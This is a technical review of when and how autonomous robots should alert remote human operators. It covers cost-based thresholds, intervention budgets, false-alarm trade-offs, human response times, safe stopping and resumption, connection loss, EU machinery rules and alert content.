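*Hazard alerting based on probabilistic models* (2011), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compared policies that maximise expected utility with fixed thresholds. The expected-utility policy did better when events were highly unpredictable, because delaying or changing an alert matters more then. Under some system settings and operating conditions, the fixed threshold performed about as well. In manipulation, a fixed threshold would therefore be adequate for a check before the arm moves in a still room, but a poorer choice where people and other robots come and go.

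The laboratory's worked examples come from aviation, where the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend. *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) sets the cost of an alert at a thousandth of the cost of a conflict, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Reversing an alert costs ten times as much as issuing one. The pilot needs five seconds to respond, so the best policy issues no alert in the last five seconds, when a conflict may be more likely than ever but the pilot can no longer prevent it. A threshold on *p* alone would issue an alert then. The cost rule avoids this mistake if the robot keeps *q* up to date, because *q* equals *p* when the operator has no time to act, and *p* then can't exceed *q* + *H*/*L*.

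In simulation, the optimised policy clearly outperformed TCAS, whose rules engineers had tuned by hand over decades. *Optimal Driver Warning Generation in Dynamic Driving Environment* (2024) takes a similar approach to driver warnings, modelling how the driver will react to each warning and how the traffic will then move. Its results also come only from simulation.

The drawback is the amount of modelling and computation. Storing the full table of costs for two aircraft would have taken over a terabyte. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos cut it to 500 megabytes by solving the vertical and horizontal motion separately, which works because the alerts don't affect the horizontal motion. The motion of a gripper in a cluttered printer can't be separated this way. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) also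 warn that engineers may not be able to follow the resulting logic directly, which complicates certification. They note that alerting on the estimated probability of a conflict isn't optimal but may come close, and an operator can at least understand a threshold of 1.5%.

### Asking where help will make a difference

A high *p* isn't a reason to call if *q* is just as high. In *To ask for help or not to ask*, Papallas and Dogar (2022) built a system that directly predicts the difference between *p* and *q*. Their simulated robots reach for an object at the back of a crowded warehouse shelf, pushing other objects out of the way. One operator helps the whole fleet by choosing which object a robot should push and roughly where to push it.

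Each robot plans by starting with a motion, trying eight randomly altered versions in a physics simulator, keeping the one with the lowest penalty, and repeating. The penalty is higher when the gripper is farther from the target, when objects make hard contact, and when another object is in the way inside the hand. The search can get stuck at a motion that no small change improves. An earlier version of the system called the operator once the search was stuck, after 25 rounds on average.

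The newer version calls before that. One neural network predicts what the cost will be ten rounds later if the robot carries on alone, and another predicts what it will be with the operator's help. Their inputs are the number of objects on the shelf and the cost terms from the last three rounds. The predicted gain is

gain = predicted cost alone − predicted cost with help

Robots that request help submit these gains as bids during a two-second window, and the operator helps the highest bidder. Papallas reports in a doctoral thesis on the system that it called for help after six rounds on average. Planning was significantly faster than with the earlier version for fleets of up to 20 robots, but the advantage had disappeared at 30, probably because so many robots were left waiting.

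The predictions were rough. The root-mean-square error was 59 for the cost without help and 157 for the cost with help, while the gains in one window with six bidders ranged only from 4 to 67. The ranking in that window was still right. When the earlier system worked on the same six shelves, it got stuck or failed on the three with the highest gains and solved the other three without help. This is one example, chosen for illustration, but it suggests that a bid can be useful for ordering requests even if it estimates the saving poorly.

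The gain corresponds to (*p* − *q*)*L* in the cost rule, but it is measured in planning cost instead of dollars. There is no fixed *H*, and competing bids determine how large the gain must be for a robot to get the operator. A robot bidding alone needs only a positive gain, but when several robots bid, it has to outbid the others.

### Reliability against the number of interventions

More intervention usually means fewer failures. Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*. They used the OpenVLA policy to control a simulated Franka arm as it fetched a block from a drawer and sorted objects on a cluttered table. The policy always succeeded with normal lighting, textures and camera quality, so the informative runs are those in which the researchers altered the scene.

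Their supervisor estimates the risk of failure at every step, mainly from the policy's own confidence. If the risk is below 20%, the policy continues. Between 20% and 50%, the robot pauses and looks again, and at 50% or above, a conventional motion planner takes over. To calibrate the estimate, they divide the log-odds of success by a constant, about 2.5 for the drawer. An estimated 95% chance of success becomes 76%, so the estimated risk rises from 5% to about 24% and the robot pauses. Calibration cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates in the altered scenes from 30 percentage points to 10.

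They compared this supervisor with three alternatives: no supervision, a supervisor that called the planner only after a failure, and one that used an uncalibrated threshold and handed over to the planner without the pause. The figures are averages over the altered scenes.

| Control | Success | Runs with a collision | Interventions per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 57.5% | 71.7% | 0 | 1.5 s |
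| Planner after a failure | 61.0% | 72.4% | 1.5 | 2.0 s |
| Calibrated supervisor | 77.2% | 66.9% | 11.5 | 5.1 s |
| Uncalibrated threshold | 89.5% | 43.4% | 21.6 | 8.7 s |

The uncalibrated threshold gave the best results but needed nearly twice as many interventions. Any threshold on the calibrated score has an equivalent on the raw one, so the gap must come largely from where each threshold lay and what the robot did on crossing it, not from calibration itself. Ghaleb and colleagues chose 50% without comparing costs, because the estimated risk often rose to about that level before a collision. Under the cost rule, a 50% threshold makes sense only if an intervention costs nearly half as much as a failure or if interventions often fail. An automatic takeover that takes a fraction of a second would usually justify a lower threshold.

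The interventions often failed to prevent contact. Of the collision contacts that remained under the calibrated supervisor, 64% happened while the robot was pausing or looking again, and 28% while the planner was in control. The study therefore supports keeping a realistic *q* in the rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), lists interventions triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of robot safety.

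No person took part in the study, and a remote operator could not have responded 11 times in five seconds. Intervention rate is a useful measure of an operator's workload only if each continuous episode of trouble counts as one call. For example, in the study's unsupervised runs, the risk passed 50% on an average of 14.5 steps per run, but only about 61 of every 100 runs passed 50% at all.

### Working backwards from a budget

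If nobody can put a dollar value on a failure, it may be easier to agree on a budget for how many calls an operator can handle. The developer runs the monitor on a representative mix of tasks without calling the operator, records the highest score in each task, and sets the threshold so that the expected number of calls fits the budget. For a budget of five calls per 100 tasks, a developer with scores from 100 tasks sets the threshold just below the fifth-highest. The mix has to include failed runs because the operator has to answer real alarms too, whereas a conformal threshold is based on successful runs. *RESCUE* mentions ThriftyDAgger, a method for teaching robots through human corrections, as earlier work on such budgets.

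Ghaleb and colleagues' logs show how the choice would work in their altered scenes, where 42.5 of every 100 unsupervised runs failed. They report the share of failed and successful runs that cross each threshold, from which the calls per 100 runs follow:

| Risk threshold | Calls | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 41.3 | 19.7 |
| 0.6 | 43 | 36.5 | 6.8 |
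| 0.7 | 33 | 33.3 | 0.1 |

A budget of 45 calls leads to a threshold of 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds about four calls for each extra failure caught, and lowering it again to 0.4 adds about 16. If a call costs $10, each extra failure caught costs about $37 at the first step and $160 at the second. Anyone who would pay $100 to prevent a failure should choose 0.5, so even a rough estimate of *L* helps.

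A budget also implies a price for each call. If it raises the threshold at the $2,000 printer to 6%, with *q* still at 1%, the robot is turning down help that would save up to (6% − 1%) × $2,000 = $100 per call. If a call costs only $10, that is an argument for a second operator. A fixed budget also doesn't grow on a bad day, when more tasks are in trouble and more calls would be worthwhile.

### Is the alarm worth acting on?

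An accurate alarm can still come too late or lead to a response that makes things worse. *RESCUE* tests for this by replaying the same moment with different responses, which only a simulator allows. During each run, the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. It then restores a saved state and runs the rest of the task several times, with small random changes to the arm's movements. In some replays the policy continues, while in others the robot first follows a scripted recovery in which it freezes, lowers and releases whatever it is holding, pulls back and returns control to the policy. The study covers 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 replays, using the policies OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

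A saved state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate puts the chance of success at 50% or more. That takes three successes in four replays, or 10 in 16. The recoverability horizon is the last recoverable state in a run. In one failed run, it was step 48 of 220, and by step 56 there was no chance of success.

The horizon depends on the response as well as on the robot's situation. In a set of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT runs, 14 had a recoverable state if the policy continued, compared with 33 if the scripted recovery took over. In the 13 runs that were recoverable either way, the script moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. But when the researchers weakened the policy with random movement errors, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Recoverability can also return after it is lost. In 8 of 20 runs that the researchers replayed more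 thoroughly, the chance of success with the script fell and later rose.

To judge whether an alarm pays, *RESCUE* calculates the effect of a simpler response, which is to stop, reset the scene and start again. The question is how many false alarms the savings can cover. As before, a share *f* of tasks fail and the monitor catches a share *r* of them. Each catch saves *S* and each false alarm wastes *W*. Catches therefore save *f* × *r* × *S* per task, and false alarms at a rate of *a* per successful run waste (1 − *f*) × *a* × *W*. The two are equal when

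*a* = *f*/(1 − *f*) × *r* × *S*/*W*

The stop-and-reset calculation measures losses in resets and counts the time of a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset. Catching a failure saves only the time left before the limit at step 220, because every failure ran to that limit and would have needed a reset anyway. A false alarm adds a reset and another attempt, but saves the time left in the run it stopped.

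OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs in the altered scenes. One monitor tracked how long the gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre between consecutive checkpoints. It caught 88% of failures, at step 133 on average. Each catch saved about 0.09 resets and each false alarm wasted about 1.24, so the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The researchers had aimed for 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, and using the monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task.

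Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first step, the acceptable false-alarm rate would hardly be higher. It would be only 2.8 to 3.3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5. Within these ranges, the rate depends on when the false alarms occur and how long the interrupted runs would have lasted.

Standard tests had not revealed the problem. The researchers evaluated real monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and test set, using five measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. Yet acting on the alarms did not clearly cost less than never intervening in any of the 15. The discrepancy arose partly because every failed run lasted 220 steps, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When the test used only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the gripper-movement monitor fell from 0.98 to 0.64. A simple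 timer that stopped every run at step 168 added only 0.004 resets per task, far fewer than the gripper-movement monitor added.

The researchers also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight cases, the lowest-cost threshold never set off the alarm in the test. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still wasn't clearly better than doing nothing. Alarms did better when failures were common. With the weakened policies, a monitor modelled on SAFE lowered costs in three of six tests.

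These results cover a script and a reset, not a remote operator, who might free a jammed part that no script can handle or might take ten minutes to answer. The simulated failures also broke nothing. If a collision damages a $2,000 printer, preventing it saves far more than ending a run early when it would have timed out anyway, so the formula still applies to such a robot but the 2.0 to 3.3% limit doesn't.

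Suppose that 5% of a robot's tasks fail and the monitor catches 80% of the failures in time. The operator's help saves $20 per catch after the cost of the call, and each false alarm wastes $10. Then

*a* = 0.05/0.95 × 0.8 × $20/$10 ≈ 8.4%

In 1,000 tasks, the 40 catches save $800, which equals the cost of 80 false alarms. The alarm therefore breaks even when it goes off in 8.4% of the 950 tasks that would have succeeded. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it saves about $325 per 1,000 tasks. At 26.5%, the rate the SAFE-style monitor reached in *RESCUE*, it would lose about $1,700.

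With the $2,000 loss from the printer example, each catch saves nearly 100 times as much, which raises the break-even rate above 100%. The robot should then call on every task. The cost rule gives the same result, since a 5% risk is well above 1.5%. With the original $20 saving, the break-even rate falls as the robot becomes more reliable. If only 1% of tasks fail, it drops to 1.6%, and a conformal threshold would need at least 61 successful runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate that low.

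## When to alert, and what the robot does while it waits

A call to the operator is worth paying for only if help can arrive before the damage is done. After the first sign of trouble, five things have to happen in order. The monitor detects the problem, the alert and images reach the operator, the operator notices, the operator works out what is wrong, and the correction travels back and takes effect. The call can prevent the harm only if

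*t*detect + *t*send + *t*notice + *t*understand + *t*correct < *T*

where *T* is the time from the first sign until the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a gripper is moving towards the side of the printer at 0.10 m/s with 0.25 m of clearance (all values here are assumed). It will hit the printer in 2.5 seconds. Detection takes 0.5 seconds and the network 0.2 seconds each way. The arm needs 1 cm to brake, which it would cover in 0.1 seconds at its current speed. That leaves the operator 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and press a button, which is probably too little for somebody called away from other work.

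If the robot brakes on its own as soon as the monitor detects the problem, it travels 5 cm during detection and 1 cm while braking, and stops 19 cm from the printer. The operator can then take ten seconds or ten minutes to respond. The robot therefore has to stop itself and let the operator decide what happens next.

Moving more slowly is a poor substitute. If the operator needs 20 seconds, the gripper can approach at only about 12 mm/s, and a reach of 60 cm takes 50 seconds. Even an operator who watches constantly may react too late to prevent a collision. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (Chen, Aijaz and Deng, 2026) cites an average human reaction time of about 500 milliseconds to unexpected robot behaviour, and a time to contact of about 200 milliseconds in a robot collision.

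### How long people take to respond

Most measurements of response time come from driving, where a partly automated car asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. This mean is longer than the 1.5 seconds in the printer example.

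A time budget based on the mean would also be too short for many people. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier work by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. A few very slow responses stretched the distribution, so Eriksson and Stanton argued for reporting all of it instead of a single average. The slow responses matter most for a robot that keeps moving while it waits.

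Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, gave 37 people in a driving simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice before the car gave up control. The drivers were busy with another task, and there was no hazard ahead. On average they took over with 1.27, 4.61 and 8.27 seconds left, or after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. Tripling the notice added only about one second to the average response. But individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.4 seconds at 8 seconds' notice, so a driver one standard deviation slower than that average would have missed a 4-second deadline. The drivers also rated the 4-second takeovers as more rushed than the 12-second ones.

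In a separate experiment, Gomaa and colleagues gave 29 drivers a warning 7 seconds before a collision. The drivers who responded took about 2.7 seconds on average, but 18 warnings got no response in time. Fifteen of those appeared on a tablet beside the steering wheel, and the other three appeared in the driver's line of sight. Averaging only the answered warnings makes the system look safer than it is.

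Somebody on call for several robots would probably need longer to take over than these drivers did. The drivers were already at the wheel, facing the road, and only had to press a button under the thumb. A remote operator may first have to open the right camera feed and work out which way the arm is facing. In the system described in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, the operator steers the arm with a stylus and must also match the stylus's angle to the bolt driver's before taking over.

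Network delay slows the correction as well as the alert. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people who steered a mobile robot remotely drove more slowly and less accurately as the delay grew. The first significant drop in both speed and accuracy came at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A 300-millisecond delay therefore lengthens the correction by more than 300 milliseconds, because the operator slows down to compensate.

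### Before the motion, during it or after a stop

Before the arm moves, the operator has no deadline, because waiting takes up the robot's time but makes nothing worse. This is the best time to ask about a risk that the robot can compute from its scan and plan, such as a narrow gap between the gripper and the printer. A check at this stage can't detect a part that slips halfway through the motion or a person who walks up later.

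The bolting system makes this kind of check after every step, and the robot continues only once the operator confirms the result. This catches errors between steps but takes up the operator's attention even on jobs that go well.

The robot can respond to new events by alerting the operator during the motion, but if it keeps moving, the operator has only what is left of *T*. If the robot stops before calling, the deadline usually disappears, but every false alarm interrupts the work, even if the operator dismisses it at once. Some failures will also have happened before the robot stops. The surgical monitor built by Huang and colleagues raised its alarms about one second after a failure began, and in one second a gripper moving at 0.10 m/s travels 10 cm.

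A robot can also use two thresholds, a lower one to warn the operator that a call may be coming and a higher one to stop the arm. If the warning arrives 10 seconds before the stop and the operator needs 15 seconds to respond, the robot is idle for 5 seconds instead of 15. However, the lower threshold also produces more needless warnings. In the altered scenes that Ghaleb and colleagues tested, a slightly lower threshold nearly doubled the false alarms.

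### Measured lead times

Lead time depends on which event marks its end. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) measured it up to the moment a human operator took over. The paper's monitor tracks a real two-armed robot at Chef Robotics that assembles sandwiches from six ingredients. Twice a second, the monitor computes a failure probability from the last eight seconds of camera images and joint positions.

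One version of the monitor was trained only on mistakes that people had marked by hand. Another was also trained on the robot's log of when operators had taken over. Adding the log raised the median lead time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds, and the share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%. Both versions were tested on 24 runs not used in training, with thresholds set so that each wrongly flagged 5% of good frames. A typical run lasts 73 seconds, or 146 frames, so 5% is about seven frames in a run that goes well. An alert counted towards the lead time only if it persisted over consecutive frames.

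Sa and colleagues caution that the operators' interventions also served as the ground truth, so the 95% measures agreement with the operators rather than with an independent definition of failure. They exempt the lead time from this caveat because the takeover time comes directly from the log. But the 2.4-second lead is measured against the moment a watching operator took over, not the start of the failure, and Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds. Part of the lead may also come from the training labels, which put the start of each mistake 1.5 seconds before the takeover. The monitor only advises the operator, and Sa and colleagues didn't test it as a trigger for stopping the robot.

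Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, measured lead time up to the dangerous event itself, for mobile robots navigating around people and obstacles. They ran three general-purpose vision-language models on recordings that contained 86 unsafe events, such as a bump or a very close pass. For each event they calculated the least useful lead time:

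*T*required = *T*reaction + *T*brake + *T*margin

The braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. At 0.8 m/s and 0.8 m/s², for example, it is one second. Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as actionable if it came at least *T*required before the event, but no more than *T*required plus a set allowance before it. They varied the allowance from 1 to 5 seconds.

Too-early warnings were the most common outcome in every configuration tested for timing. The configuration with the most actionable warnings gave 9 with a 1-second allowance and 19 with a 5-second allowance. With 5 seconds, another 49 warnings came too early and 11 too late, and it missed 7 of the 86 events. Another configuration warned before 84 events, but at most 18 of those warnings were actionable.

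"Too early" here means too early for a robot that can brake by itself. A warning 12 seconds ahead would fall outside the window in most cases but might suit a remote operator who needs 10 seconds to respond. But a model that warns most of the time will nearly always have warned before an accident, and the counts cover only the 86 real events, so they leave out false alarms. The recordings also can't show whether a robot that acted on the warnings would have avoided any of the events.

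*Predictive vision-language monitoring for proactive safety in robot task execution* tested how far ahead a monitor should forecast when its alarm stops the robot, but only in simulation. A mobile robot crossed a house where a person was likely to walk into its path. The robot succeeded in 76% of trials when the monitor forecast half a second ahead and in 89% when it forecast one second ahead. Forecasting two or three seconds ahead brought no further gain.

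The model ran on a remote server, and in a separate timing test on images of a robot arm, its first usable answer took 1.14 seconds on average. A correct forecast limited to the next second would therefore often arrive after the collision. The model probably flagged danger further ahead than it was instructed to. A robot that depends on such a model also needs a faster check for nearby obstacles.

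The same work tried a simple check that uses only the laser scanner:

time to collision = (*d* − *d*safe)/*v*closing

If an obstacle is 1.5 m away and approaching at 0.8 m/s, and the robot must keep 0.5 m clear, the formula gives 1.25 seconds before the obstacle enters that space. When this time fell below one second, the robot cancelled its motion and backed up half a metre. This prevented a collision in 18 of the 27 trials where one threatened, and caused no needless interruptions in 30 safe trials. But the formula covers only obstacles in front of the scanner, and it can't detect a part slipping from the gripper.

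### Stopping without adding to the danger

Sometimes the safest way to stop a robot is to leave its motors powered. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power, and a category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. Category 2 is often the best choice for a robot that is waiting for an operator with a part in its gripper, because the arm can hold its posture and retreat when told to. If the motors or their controller are the problem, the power has to go off.

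The base has to brake without tipping over. As a rough rule for a rigid robot whose wheels don't slip, it starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds

*a* = *g* × *d*/*h*

where *g* is 9.81 m/s², *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *d* is its horizontal distance behind the front wheels. Suppose *h* is 0.8 m. With the arm folded and *d* at 0.15 m, the limit is about 1.8 m/s², and a robot driving at 1 m/s needs at least 27 cm to stop. If an outstretched arm with a heavy part reduces *d* to 0.05 m, the limit falls to 0.6 m/s² and the stopping distance grows to 82 cm. The time budget therefore depends on the arm's posture and load as well as on the speed. A robot that folds its arm before driving can stop in a third of the distance.

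Whether the robot should keep or release its load depends on what the gripper is doing. A robot carrying a finished part should normally hold on, since dropping the part could damage it or hurt somebody. If the gripper has closed on a person's hand, it should open, because a rigid hold keeps up the pressure. A rigid arm pushing a bolt into a misaligned hole also keeps up the pressure, so the bolting system uses active compliance, in which the controller measures contact forces and lets the arm give way to them.

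A stopped robot can itself be a hazard. It may be blocking an emergency exit or a forklift's route, or holding an open container at an angle. If another robot's arm is swinging towards it, standing still may not prevent a collision. A legged humanoid may fall if its motors lose power in mid-step. In these cases the robot has to finish a short movement before it waits, such as backing out of the printer, setting the container down or driving to a parking spot.

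The predictive monitoring system prepares such a movement in advance. Its planner chooses one fallback action for each plan, such as waiting, backing up or retracting the arm. In the simulated house, removing the fallback lowered the success rate from 89% to 80%, even though the robot still stopped and replanned. Having only one fallback for a whole plan is a weakness for manipulation, because retracting the arm is sensible before a grasp but may tear something loose once the gripper is holding a part that is still attached to the printer.

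The robot also has to start the fallback while the task is still recoverable. *RESCUE* showed with its recoverability horizon that the last recoverable moment depends on the response, so a robot that needs three seconds to set down a container has to start sooner than one that only needs to freeze.

### When to start again

Robots have resumed automatically after such stops for years. *Robust Shared Autonomy for Mobile Manipulation with Continuous Scene Monitoring* (Merkt, Yang and colleagues, 2017) described a two-armed robot on a wheeled base that cleared objects off tables while people moved around it. The robot compared the key postures still ahead of it with a map of the scene, which it updated 13 times a second. If a posture would now cause a collision, the robot halted and asked the operator for input. It kept watching and resumed once the path was clear. Alternatively, it could make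 a new plan when a countdown ran out. The robot also asked for approval when it wasn't confident that it could proceed safely.

Checking the path took about 50 milliseconds. At 0.10 m/s, the gripper would travel less than 1.5 cm during one map update and one check, which leaves plenty of room in the printer example. Merkt and colleagues tested two table-clearing scenarios with more than 20 variations of each, but they don't report how often the robot halted needlessly or failed to halt.

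If a robot stops and resumes at the same threshold, a noisy risk score can make it stop and start repeatedly. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, this happens when a person's sleeve moves at the edge of the path and the score wavers between 0.58 and 0.62. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using a lower threshold for resuming than for stopping. The robot might stop at 0.6 and resume only after the score has stayed below 0.3 for one second.

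*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots whose learned policies plan a short series of movements at a time. The software uses the planned movements to work out a corridor, the part of the camera image that the arm is about to pass through. It predicts how the corridor should look if all goes well and ignores changes that the robot itself causes. It raises an alarm only when an unexpected change inside the corridor persists for a set number of frames. The alarm ends only after the corridor has stayed clear for another set number of frames, and contact forces at the joints can prolong it.

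In recordings of two tabletop arms, the monitor flagged 97% of lasting obstructions and 7% of brief ones, such as a hand passing through. A monitor that checked whether the whole image was unusual flagged 99% of the lasting obstructions but also 90% of the brief ones.

When the alarm goes off, the robot holds its position and grasp and stores which policy it was running. The software then tries sources of help in a fixed order. If the robot has a skill that can clear the problem without disturbing what it is holding, it uses that skill. If not, another robot that can reach the spot helps, and the software calls a person only when no robot can. This order reduces calls, but it is based on feasibility, not on cost or safety. Under the cost rule, asking a free operator a quick question could be better than sending a second arm into a crowded space.

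Zhou and colleagues connected their own monitor and two others to the same stopping and routing software, then disturbed the robots' work in 20 trials with each monitor. The two others were a monitor modelled on Römer and colleagues' runtime failure predictor and a large vision-language model.

| Monitor | Correct alarm | Correct resumption | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime failure predictor | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
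| Vision-language model | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| PATCH | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The differences in the alarm column are too small to mean much with 20 trials, but the differences in resumption are large. A monitor can be good at detecting a problem but poor at detecting when it has ended, in which case the robot may stay stopped or resume at the wrong moment. Studies that score only the alarms don't measure this.

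In the recoveries Zhou and colleagues illustrate, the second arm removes an obstacle from a towel and sets a fallen rack upright, so these examples don't test the handover to a person. The system also needs calibrated cameras in fixed positions, and Zhou and colleagues list mobile operation among its limitations. On a mobile manipulator, the camera moves with the base, so the software would have to keep track of where the corridor is.

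A clear corridor is enough for the robot to resume only if an obstruction was the sole problem. If a part has slipped in the gripper, the path may look clear even though the planned grasp is no longer valid. After an operator has moved the arm or the part, the robot should scan again and compute a new risk estimate before it continues, because the old plan started from a different position.

### If nobody answers

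The system built by Zhou and colleagues resumes only when the obstruction has gone, however long that takes. Merkt and colleagues describe a countdown that leads to a new plan rather than the old one. Neither design treats the operator's silence as permission. If a robot goes ahead after 30 seconds without an answer, the plans that triggered the call will run unsupervised whenever the operator is busiest.

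The threshold formula that accounts for the possibility that the operator won't help assumes that the robot goes ahead alone if no help comes. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a dropped plastic cup, but not when the risk of injury is above its separate limit, or when the robot could ruin a $2,000 printer and can safely wait.

If nobody answers in time, the robot can move to a better place to wait. For example, it could back its arm out of the printer after 30 seconds, then set the part down, park and call somebody else after two minutes. These times should depend on how long the current hold remains safe. Holding up a heavy part heats the arm's motors and drains the battery, so the robot can wait much longer once it has set the part down. Each of these movements needs its own risk check, and if none passes, the robot has to stay where it is and keep calling.

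### Loss of connection

A broken connection cuts off the operator's view and control, so the robot has to detect the break itself. A common method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the operator's station sends at regular intervals. If the signal is due every 100 milliseconds and the robot stops after missing three in a row, a gripper moving at 0.10 m/s travels about 3 cm before it starts to brake.

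The robot's next action should depend on the kind of command it last received. In the bolting system, the arm keeps following the last reference, and its compliance limits the force if it touches something. This brings the arm to rest if the reference is a target position, but a target speed would keep it moving until it hit something, so speed commands need an expiry time.

*Prompt2Auto* (2025) takes the opposite approach. If the connection fails or the delay becomes too long during teleoperation, the robot detects the problem and completes the current skill on its own. This avoids leaving a job half done, and it makes sense if the robot could already do the job and the person was steering for some other reason. It is risky after an escalation, because the operator took control when the robot's own estimate of failure was high, and losing the connection doesn't lower that estimate.

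According to NDTV (2026), a humanoid robot's remote-control connection reportedly failed during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. The robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to restrain it, and they appeared to have trouble powering it down. NDTV gives no technical explanation, so it isn't clear whether the lost connection caused the thrashing or whether both had another cause. Either way, a stop command sent over the remote link can't reach the robot once the link is down. The robot needs an onboard stop that works without the link, and people nearby need a switch they can reach without getting close to moving limbs.

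### Legal requirements for remote supervision

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers robot applications and cells. The standard is voluntary, but Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the European Union's new machinery law, is binding. As corrected in July 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027.

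The regulation has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which works without an operator's permanent involvement. It describes a supervisory function as non-permanent remote surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts from the machine and can give it limited orders. This is close to the human-on-call arrangement that Gupta proposed in 2015.

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires such machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are possible only when the supervisor can see the areas where the machine moves and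 works, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The permitted orders cover a safe hold and a restart, but apparently not guiding a gripper through a difficult grasp. To offer that help, a manufacturer would probably have to provide it as a separate control function. The last requirement also seems hard to reconcile with a robot that keeps working alone after losing its link to the supervisor.

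## What the operator needs to see and can send back

The EU regulation requires a complete and accurate view of the machine, but an operator who has just been helping another robot also has to understand that view quickly. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness. The autonomous-boat study *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) uses Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

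For a robot that has stopped in front of a printer, perception covers which robot it is, what it was doing and where the collision might happen. Comprehension covers why it stopped and how the risk compares with the limit. Projection covers the likely result of each response and how long the decision can wait. The alert also has to list the possible responses, because an operator can understand the problem without knowing what help the robot can accept.

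### A complete alert

The framework that Al-Hussaini and colleagues published in 2022 is meant to give the operator "timely, actionable information". With the figures from the earlier printer example, a complete alert might read:

Suppose robot 2 stops at printer 4 while fetching a finished part because its gripper may hit the left wall. The operator needs to see that the gripper is empty and still outside the door, and that the collision risk is 2.3%, above the 1.5% limit. The operator also needs the reason for the risk. The camera gets no depth reading from the glossy wall, so the wall's position comes from the stored map, and the robot's heading may be half a degree off. The clearance is 20 mm, and the typical error is 10 mm. It is safe to wait, and the printer's next job starts in 12 minutes. The operator can approve the path, add a point for the gripper to pass through, take manual control,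 or have the robot park 40 cm closer, which lowers the risk to 0.3% but blocks the aisle for two minutes. The robot does not move until the operator answers.

The full alert lets the operator apply knowledge the robot lacks, such as whether a forklift needs the aisle or whether somebody moved the printer this morning. An alert that gave only "risk 2.3%" would be much less useful, because the robot has already compared 2.3% with 1.5% and the operator could do little more than repeat the comparison.

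The full alert is about 120 words long and takes half a minute to read at four words a second. That delay is acceptable while the robot is in a safe hold, but an experienced operator should be able to act on the top line and a picture.

### What operators of boats and cars needed

Christensen and colleagues tested a handover on a real 5-metre boat in a harbour. None of the five participants had steered a vehicle remotely, and three had never driven a boat. They had to imagine being responsible for ten ferries. The boat came across a diver's flag on a buoy, which the participants hadn't been told about, and the experimenters triggered the alert by hand. A vision-language model chose an evasive path and wrote an explanation. The participant came to the control station only after that, much as an on-call operator would.

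All five understood at least roughly what was wrong, took over and steered safely to a dock. But they reported gaps at every level of situation awareness:

- Perception: they were unsure when the system had detected the problem. The map showed this, but it was on a different screen from the camera view, and people watching one often missed details on the other.
- Comprehension: several couldn't tell whether the boat was already steering itself away or only suggesting it.
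- Projection: they wanted the boat's predicted path and a safe corridor drawn in the camera view, with continuous tracking of the hazard.

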